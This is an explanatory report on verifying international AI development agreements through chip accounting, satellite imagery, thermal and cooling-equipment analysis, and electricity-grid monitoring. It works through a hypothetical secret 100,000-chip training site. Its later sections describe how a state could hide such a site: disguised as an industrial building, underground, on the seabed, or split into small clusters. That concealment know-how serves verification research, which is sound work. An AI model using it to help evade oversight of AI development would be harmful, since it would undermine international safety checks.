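# Verifying an AI Development Agreement with Energy Monitoring, Compute Audits and Chip-Level Controls

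## What has to be verified, and what a secret AI programme would need

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. An AI development agreement would commit states to limit how they build the most capable AI systems, for instance by capping the computation used for any one system, or by halting further work until a system passes agreed safety tests. States would hesitate to sign without a way to detect cheating, since a party that held back alone would fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, gives this as the reason such agreements may depend on verification. The proposed methods are of three kinds: monitoring energy use from satellites and the electricity grid, auditing how data centres use their computing power, and building tracking or limits into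 the chips. The verifier is the state or body that does the checking, and the inspected party is the state or company being checked.

Some of the demand for such methods now comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to back international work on the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. More than 1,200 employees had signed it by 30 July, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories did not promise to slow down, but they want the option, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *More than 1,200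 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. No company can credibly take that option alone while less cautious rivals carry on. Whether the remedy has to be an agreement between states is disputed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability. Lifland (2026), responding to the sequel in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that restraint within the United States would not allow enough time, because making the technology safe would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, a long enough slowdown needs China's participation and a way for each side to check the other.

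### Models, chips and power

The systems in question are models, each consisting of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input, such as a question, to compute an output, such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model guesses the next fragment of a word (a token), and the software shifts every parameter slightly in whichever direction would have improved the guess. After trillions of repetitions, the guesses are good enough that the model can write working computer programs one token at a time. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems instead of predicting text, but they use the same kind of arithmetic on the same machines.

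The unit for that arithmetic is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication on a chip. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Running the finished model is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the operations needed for training, but a developer that serves millions of users, or runs thousands of copies of a model as research assistants, can use as many chips for inference as for training. The term "compute" covers both these calculations and the capacity to perform them.

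Ordinary processors are far too slow for the job, so developers use AI chips, which perform many multiplications at once. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A server holds eight H100s, and a data centre links thousands of servers so that they can work on one model together. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. *Methodology*, the research organisation Epoch AI's documentation for a public database of AI data centres, describes sites that produce so much heat that the cooling equipment extends around the building or onto its roof, usually near rows of backup generators and a substation.

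The power use of such a site can mean IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which also includes cooling and everything else on the site. Confusing the two can make an estimate wrong by 40%. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

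### Why a verifier counts chips

An AI programme needs ideas, code, data, staff, chips and electricity. Controlling the ideas and code would address the main concern most directly, but a verifier has almost no hope of seeing them. The trillion parameters of the model above, at one byte each, fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive, and the training code takes up far less space. Electricity in bulk is hard to hide, but smelters, steelworks and towns use it too, so accounting for every megawatt would mean examining a country's whole economy. AI chips have narrower uses than electricity and a much larger physical footprint than data or algorithms. Baker and colleagues therefore focus on accounting for chips. Power use then helps indicate where the chips are and how heavily they are being used.

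Baker and colleagues point out that tests of the AI products companies sell would miss any model that a company or an army keeps to itself. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester's questions and arrange for harmless answers.

Counting chips misses small projects. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Below that level, a verifier would need more precise instruments and would have to intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware. They suggest that a threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, given how large frontier projects had already become by early 2025. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve.

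### Four claims that add up to compliance

Verification starts from a declaration, the inspected party's own report of its AI chips, its data centres and what it used them for. A data centre with AI chips that the party has left out of this report is an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues, who took a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency as their starting point, break the verifier's task into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

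- The party did the work it declared, as it declared it.
- The declared work is allowed under the agreement.
- Declared sites did no large-scale work that the party failed to declare.
- The party has no large undeclared sites.

If all four are true, the inspected party is complying. Any large computation it has run must have taken place at a declared site, because no undeclared site is large enough. It must also appear in the declaration, because the declared sites ran nothing large that was left out. The declaration describes it accurately, and the agreement allows work of that description.

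A cheat needs only one of the four to be false. A company could pass off a training run as a scientific simulation. It could declare a forbidden run and hope that nobody notices the missing approval. It could report its work for customers truthfully while using idle chips at the same site for something else, or it could build an undeclared site. A cheat would sensibly pick whichever of these the verifier is least likely to catch, and Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier would detect each of the first three violations 95% of the time, but an undeclared site only 30% of the time. A government planning a violation would build the undeclared site, so money spent on improving the other detection rates would be wasted.

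The elimination argument has a gap, because a party could do half of a forbidden project with spare capacity at declared sites and the other half at an undeclared site, keeping each half below the size that counts as large. To close it, Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin, in which the verifier sets the threshold for each check at, say, half of what the agreement as a whole forbids. The argument also covers only parties to the agreement. A state that hosts many AI chips and stays outside the agreement can misuse them or rent them to a party that has promised to abstain. Since no check yields certainty, the verifier has to decide how much confidence is enough, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% as a level it might accept.

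Only the claim that declared work is allowed depends on what the agreement says. Verifiers need accurate descriptions and a full list of sites whether the rule is a ceiling on operations, compulsory safety tests or a complete halt, so researchers can work on verification before anyone has settled the rule. Settling the rule is a separate problem. IFP, a Washington think tank that examined the July statement, calls the word "pacing" vague and suggests that governments first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. Even if a verifier proved that a party stayed below a ceiling on operations, the party could still have built something dangerous.

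### How much access each check needs

What a verifier can do depends heavily on what the inspected party permits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten checks by the access they require. Five need little or no access and are called national technical means, the arms-control term for monitoring that a state can carry out without the other side's consent. They are satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, estimates of energy use, customs records and the financial traces of large purchases. Three more are on-site inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers, where inspectors could interview staff and examine training records. The last two need agreed hardware, with chips that automatically report their location or send a notice when used for forbidden work. Both also require the agreement to bind the major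 chip makers.

Verification takes more than one kind of access. From outside, a verifier can find an undeclared site and estimate the size of a declared one, but a busy data centre looks much the same from orbit whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector inside can count servers and check their serial numbers, but will learn almost nothing about what they are computing. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that inspections will probably expose forbidden training only if the chips keep logs of their own activity, so inspections would also require hardware that the parties have agreed on.

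Only some kinds of energy monitoring require consent. A state can estimate a site's consumption without anyone's consent, using grid data that its spies obtain. Meters on individual racks would provide far more detail, but the verifier would need permission to install them.

States are most familiar with the checks that need the least permission, having used satellites and customs records to police other agreements for decades. By contrast, Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unknown how well some hardware-dependent methods work in practice. Baker and colleagues group much the same tools differently, into six layers, each of which could in principle support all four claims.

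### The 100,000-chip example

The 100,000-chip example helps estimate how big a secret programme would have to be. It assumes an undeclared site with the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips that spends 90 days training one model. Each number in the calculation is open to argument.

The speed of the chip comes first. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, a coarse number format that saves time and memory. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers without the shortcut, so it halves the figure to 1.979 × 10¹⁵. This is the definition of one H100-equivalent, the unit that makes chips of different makes comparable. Chips do not keep up their theoretical speed for weeks on end, because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and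 some of them fail. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. Hence:

100,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That total is almost exactly what it would take to train the trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens. It is proportional to each factor, so with 16-bit numbers, which the H100 processes at half the speed, it would be 3.1 × 10²⁶. Training for longer also reduces the number of chips needed. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, although runs beyond roughly nine months stop being worthwhile because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. A secret programme could therefore do the same work in nine months with about 33,000 chips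 and a third of the power.

For the power itself, NVIDIA rates its server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts. That makes 1.275 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of processors and fans. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the figure to 1.45 kilowatts of IT power:

100,000 chips × 1.45 kW ≈ 145 MW of IT power

145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 175 to 200 MW of facility power

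The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, so the hidden site would need to be able to draw between a fifth and a quarter of that. Its metered use would normally be somewhat lower, because 10.2 kilowatts is a maximum.

The 12,500 servers in the example weigh 130 kilograms each, or more than 1,600 tonnes in total, not counting racks or cooling pipes. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $5.5 billion for this example, with two thirds of that going to servers and networking. Even the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a verifier who checks once a year might see the construction only once or twice.

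A programme also needs more compute than a single training run uses. Developers test ideas in many smaller runs before they commit to a large one, and they need chips to run the finished model. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a leading AI company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of total compute in late 2025, and assumes 300 megawatts when estimating the size of a single large training run. A secret programme could manage with less than such a company because it has no customers to serve, but it would still need to run the experiments.

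### The same site with other chips

The H100 is several generations old, and newer chips would make the site much smaller. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin chip at 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 8-bit training, equivalent to 8.8 H100s. About 11,300 Rubin chips, in 157 racks, could therefore replace the 100,000 H100s in the example. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt facility, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so the smaller site would need 28 megawatts. It is unclear whether the 100 megawatts include cooling. If they cover only IT power, the whole site would draw 34 to 40 megawatts.

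Chinese chips, by contrast, need more power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's Ascend chips on 170 megawatts of IT power. This data centre is the closest real counterpart to the example, and it uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly 50% more than the H100.

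| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | Facility power for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 2.1 kW | 250–290 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.45 kW | 175–200 MW |
| Nvidia Rubin | 0.2–0.28 kW | 28–40 MW |

The same violation could thus draw 28 megawatts or ten times that, so a verifier who knows only a site's power consumption cannot estimate its computing to within a factor of ten. Knowing which chips a country can get narrows the range considerably. Export controls that keep a country on less efficient chips also make its hidden sites easier to find, because they need more power for the same computing.

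A chip's performance also depends on the number format. A Rubin chip is equivalent to only four H100s with 16-bit numbers. It performs twice as many operations in the 4-bit format that Nvidia also offers for training as it does with 8 bits. An agreement that caps operations or H100-equivalents has to specify the format, or the parties will argue later about which one applies.

### Measured against the largest sites and runs

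In September 2024 the example would have been the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 1, which held the record that month, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites above 800 megawatts of IT power. The largest by power, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts, seven times as much as the example. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the most computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Dozens of legitimate sites are now at least as large as the example, so its size would no longer make it stand out.

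The example would still be a large training run. As of July 2026, the largest run of known size was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The secret site's run would be a quarter larger. Developers now rarely publish such figures, so the true record is surely higher. The LessWrong contributor estimates about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos, a model from early 2026, using the same kind of calculation as above but with 200,000 H100s instead of 100,000. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so runs under way at the end of 2026 may well be several times larger again.

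The owner of the hidden site would therefore fall behind competitors who were free to build what they liked. But if the other parties had all agreed to a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, the hidden run would use six times that many, and the site could complete four such runs a year.

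## Finding undeclared data centres with satellites

An undeclared site that draws 175 to 200 megawatts needs large buildings, a high-capacity electricity connection and cooling equipment. Satellites can normally photograph all of these. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, six of which include satellite surveillance.

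Most of the public evidence on how well satellites can find data centres comes from Epoch AI's database of AI data centres. Epoch's analysts use commercial satellite images and public documents to find the sites and estimate their capacity. Companies have announced many of these sites, so the results mainly show what analysts can learn from images of data centres that nobody has disguised.

### Searching an area

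Epoch AI's analysts usually start with a lead from a company announcement, a news report, a social media post or another database, and then look at satellite images of the area. For example, after the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that could be data centres, and their design matched that of an Amazon site the analysts already knew in Indiana. Searching for one site can also reveal others. The analysts were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, when they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

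A verifier without a lead would have to search much more widely, probably starting with coarse images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images in which each pixel covers ten metres by ten metres, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* measured plant cover in Sentinel-2 data and detected the sudden change caused by construction at nineteen large sites. Housing estates and warehouses also replace vegetation, so this step only produces a list of places to examine more closely.

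Analysts identify a data centre by looking for cooling units, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. The generators are plain, container-like boxes in regular rows, without fans. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab covered with metal frames and transformers. Seeing these features requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

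| Step | What the analyst looks for | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Notice construction | Cleared land, new buildings | 10 m |
| Recognise a data centre | Cooling units, generators, substation | 50 cm or finer |
| Estimate its power | Type of cooling unit, number and size of fans | 30 cm or finer |
| See whether it is running | Warm chillers and transformers | 3.5 m, thermal |

Commercial satellite images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, a single set covering a country the size of China would cost about $144 million. A large state could afford that and has its own satellites, but it would still need a way to examine all the images.

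Software might do the first pass. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that level. They caution that their figure for the smallest detectable site rests on this one analysis. False alarms matter just as much in a nationwide search. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, the verifier would have a thousand false leads in a country with a million large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as mostly conceptual so far, and doubts that even a trained analyst could reliably find large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic.

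### Following construction

Satellites are better at tracking a data centre's construction than at monitoring the finished building, where little changes on the outside. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Most projects take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Before the roof goes on, an image may show how the floor is laid out for rows of racks. A verifier who later becomes suspicious of a site can check archived images from those weeks.

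The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the project also fell behind schedule. The company had promised to start operations by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

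Images can therefore expose a false construction date in a declaration. The Ajman case is weaker evidence that they can reveal an unannounced site. In May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, the site consisted of two fenced yards with vehicles, materials and some temporary storage units, and it might have been any large building project.

### Telling whether a site is running

A finished building with chillers on the roof may be empty, and working data centres seldom run at full power. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity.

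Ordinary satellite images can offer clues about whether a data centre is operating. Satellite cameras often record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave coloured streaks. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats streaks on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* lists that site's capacity as zero because only a few fans show streaks and construction equipment is still there.

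Thermal images measure heat directly. The British company SatVu sells them at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and launched its second satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which SatVu published about its own product, claims that such images show when a site starts up, often days or weeks before the operator announces it, and which substations and chillers are under load. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat signatures at this resolution, but lists thermal monitoring of data centres as a subject for further research.

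One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so a sweep of China would need about 600,000 of them. A verifier would do better to point the satellite at sites it already suspects. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) note in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that clouds are also an obstacle for conventional thermal satellites. A warm roof may not belong to an AI data centre. SatVu's demonstration image shows a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which uses a great deal of electricity around the clock without training any AI models.

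### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The cooling equipment has to match the heat from the servers, so its capacity indicates how much power they can draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team concentrates on cooling because there is often little other information about a site's power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst identifies the type, counts the units and applies a formula:

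IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A data centre's cooling system removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from computing equipment, so its capacity should lie somewhere between IT power and facility power.

At one of the buildings on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit for the building states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which by the industry's standard conversion comes to 211.7 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than 1%. Since Epoch AI assumes a ratio of 1.2 between facility and IT power for Google, the overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. With an illustrative value of 1.1:

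30.1 MW × 7 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of IT power

191 MW × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW of facility power

The whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and the capacity of 199,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, one of them Omaha, and its model was nearly exact in both. Elsewhere, it compared the model's results with other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips on the site, and the results were between 77% and 118% of these reference values. That is more accurate than the product specifications would suggest, since a unit's capacity can be half or double the model's figure depending on how the operator runs it. However, Epoch AI had found larger errors at first and adjusted the model using the same reference values, so the model may be less accurate at new sites. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures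 are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. An underestimate would be harder to notice, because a large building that seems to have little cooling looks like a warehouse.

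Epoch AI reduces the risk by comparing independent sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of facility power, based on reported figures, cooling equipment or the number of chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. For an undeclared site, a verifier would probably have little more than the cooling estimate.

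### Memphis and the doubts of Heim and Pilz

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their position, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation's second case study, of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, is partly a reply to this argument.

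The analyst identified the main hall by its size and surroundings, then examined the equipment around it. The local utility had published a satellite image that labelled an 8-megawatt substation and the location of a future 150-megawatt one. A third, unlabelled substation was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. This matched the utility's later statement that it was building a substation to supply another 150 megawatts. The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at between 200 and 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

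According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The Federation thinks a satellite could have revealed the violation just as well.

Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power capacity. An analyst who has correctly identified the cooling equipment can usually estimate a site's capacity well enough to tell a 150-megawatt data centre from a 30-megawatt one. The Memphis study supports this but is not fully independent, since its author had also worked on Epoch AI's image annotations and used Epoch's cooling estimates.

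The Federation concedes that satellite images cannot show the hardware inside a building, so doubts about identifying chips remain. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site contains, it infers them from the owner's purchases and the site's opening date. For example, it would assume that a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200 chips. A verifier that finds an undeclared building may be unable to make this inference, because it may not know who owns the building or what the owner has bought.

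Another country that spots a data centre in satellite images may not know whether it contains AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites estimates that there are about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and that more than 80% of the industry's electricity goes to work other than AI. AI has grown a great deal since those estimates, but many large data centres still do other work. Some run classified government networks, so a state might refuse to explain them for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

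### Coverage of the database

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database has 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and covered about 15% of the world total.

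The chance of finding a concealed data centre could be higher than 46%, because much of the missing capacity is not hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest ones, and set out to cover the United States first. Coverage tripled in about a year as the analysts worked through more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them when its database located only 15%. Most of the chips it had not located therefore belonged to known companies. An intelligence agency with more staff, better satellites and informants should find more.

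The chance could also be far lower. Epoch AI found its sites with the help of press releases, news reports and building permits, and a government running a secret programme would try to avoid leaving any of these. The database also measures coverage by computing capacity, so a few very large, well-publicised sites count for more than dozens of obscure ones. If concealed sites held 1% of the world's AI capacity, the database could miss all of them and still reach 99% coverage.

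Measuring the chance of finding a concealed site would require a blind trial, in which analysts search for disguised data centres without knowing where they are or how many exist. The closest thing to such a test is Clymer's classifier, which was applied to data centres that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten list active concealment among the topics that need more research.

### Concealment from above

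Some ordinary data centres already lack the features that analysts look for. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, though Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, as are many substations in China and the United Arab Emirates. Backup generators are also an unreliable sign, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, and the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need to run at full load.

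Someone could exploit this variety by disguising a data centre as an industrial building. Teague and colleagues consider this the easiest form of concealment, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and workers coming and going would surprise nobody. The cooling equipment may still look out of place on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit into about 2,000 square metres but need an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The same towers would attract little attention at a large factory.

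An underground site hides the building, and the removal of excavated rock can look like mining or civil engineering. Technicians can reach the machines as easily as in any other data centre. But rock conducts heat too slowly to absorb 175 megawatts for months, so the operator needs vents, surface cooling equipment or a supply of water.

Water can carry the heat away without fans. Removing 175 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 5°C takes about 8 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river. The warm discharge may be visible in thermal images. Teague and colleagues cite a study in which satellites tracked the warm plume from a 5,900-megawatt nuclear power station in South Korea for up to 100 kilometres. The discharge from a hidden data centre would be far smaller, and harder to see if it entered the water at depth.

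Placing the whole data centre on the seabed would nearly eliminate the heat signature. Teague and colleagues examined the case of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 steel capsules at a depth of about 35 metres. They found that in most open coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. In calm water, it might warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C. Satellites would be more likely to detect the site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. A verifier can track these ships and the shipyards that make large pressure vessels.

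Repairs would be the operator's greatest difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would be interrupted about once every half hour, and many faults require someone to replug or clean a connection by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a determined state could run such a site at great expense, but that hiding a data centre underground or in an industrial building would be much easier.

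Small data centres are easier to hide. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many below 100 megawatts, which could add up to significant computing capacity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 1,000 H100-equivalents need only the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts. Once analysts know about a small site, they can follow it like any other, as Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* does for one with 33 megawatts of IT power.

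Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods would find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. They cannot rule out that a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 would escape detection if its operator tried to hide it, although they think the larger site would be difficult to conceal. They consider this range very uncertain.

### The 100,000-chip site from above

If the secret programme used H100s in an ordinary, undisguised data centre, the building would cover about 20,000 square metres at the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, and nearly ten times as much at the density Khazna announced for Ajman. It would fill between 200 and 2,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so the verifier could see it being built but could not tell what it was.

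In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, the cooling equipment would be obvious. The site would need six towers like those in Omaha, and each of their fans would be 11 pixels wide. An analyst who counted six towers would calculate:

30.1 MW × 6 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 164 MW of IT power

The true figure in the example is 145 megawatts. Applying Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 in both directions gives a range of 117 to 230 megawatts. The number of H100-equivalents then depends on the chips:

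| Chips inside | H100-equivalents for 117–230 MW |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | 56,000–110,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 81,000–159,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 420,000–1,150,000 |

Even the lowest figure would justify an urgent demand for an explanation, so the verifier would not need to know the chip type before acting. Timing could be a bigger problem, because the training run lasts only 90 days and might already be over if the verifier first examined the finished building a year after it opened.

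The same programme would be much harder to find if it used Rubin chips. It would draw 28 to 40 megawatts and might need only one tower of the Omaha type. This draw is still above the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's classifier began to miss sites, but below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which the Federation of American Scientists considers data centres large enough to study in this way. The 157 racks would fit into one hall of an existing factory, so there might be no cleared land or new roof to notice. A verifier relying on images would then probably need a tip about where to look.

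## Finding undeclared data centres through the electricity grid

Even a secret programme inside an old factory needs 28 to 40 megawatts of electricity with Rubin chips, or 175 to 200 with H100s. Unless the operator generates this electricity itself, a utility supplies it through its own lines, transformers and meters. Koopmanschap and Barten treat power monitoring and overhead images as independent, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of power.

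### The evidence and who can get it

A large new customer leaves records before it uses any electricity. The operator asks the utility for a connection, stating how much power it needs and when, and someone orders transformers and switchgear. Once the site is running, the utility meters and bills it, the region's load rises, and instruments on nearby lines register the extra current.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Access without consent |
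|---|---|---|
| Connection requests | Planned size, location and start date | Where published, otherwise by espionage |
| Equipment orders | A substation with no known customer | Partly, through foreign suppliers |
| Bills and meter readings | Size and daily pattern of each load | Only by espionage |
| Regional load data | Unexplained growth | Published figures, usually coarse |
| Measurements on the network | Sudden steps and rapid swings | Only where the verifier can place a device |

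Besides stealing grid data, a state could install its own measuring devices, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, say that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation. The disagreement is partly about scale. Spies might copy one utility's customer records, but a nationwide search needs current records from every utility. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies selling specialised data centre components could also help, through public statements or privately disclosed documents. However, a country that makes its own transformers could keep its orders for them secret.

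Even with an agreement to share data, the inspected party would control the records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), the most detailed study of grid monitoring, considers a government that trusts its own country's meters and is looking for private violators. A government that runs the secret programme itself could tell the utility to leave one customer out of the records. The verifier would then need some readings from instruments that the inspected party cannot alter.

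### Why national totals are too coarse

The simplest check would compare a country's electricity use with what its known consumers need. The United States used 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). China used 10.4 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). Dividing by the hours in a year gives the average load:

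United States: 4,195 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 479 GW

China: 10.4 trillion kWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 1,190 GW

At 200 megawatts, the 100,000-chip example would account for 0.04% of the American load and less than 0.02% of the Chinese one.

Losses are far larger. American power plants generated 4,430 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025*, which is 235 billion more than consumers used. The difference, a rough measure of the energy that lines and transformers turned into heat, averages 27 gigawatts, more than 130 times the example's load. A verifier could subtract an estimate of these losses, but the estimate would have its own error. Parshall cites a British analysis in which the uncertainty in annual distribution losses was 0.15% to 0.3% of the electricity distributed. If American loss estimates were equally accurate,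 they would be uncertain by 0.7 to 1.4 gigawatts, enough to conceal three to seven such sites.

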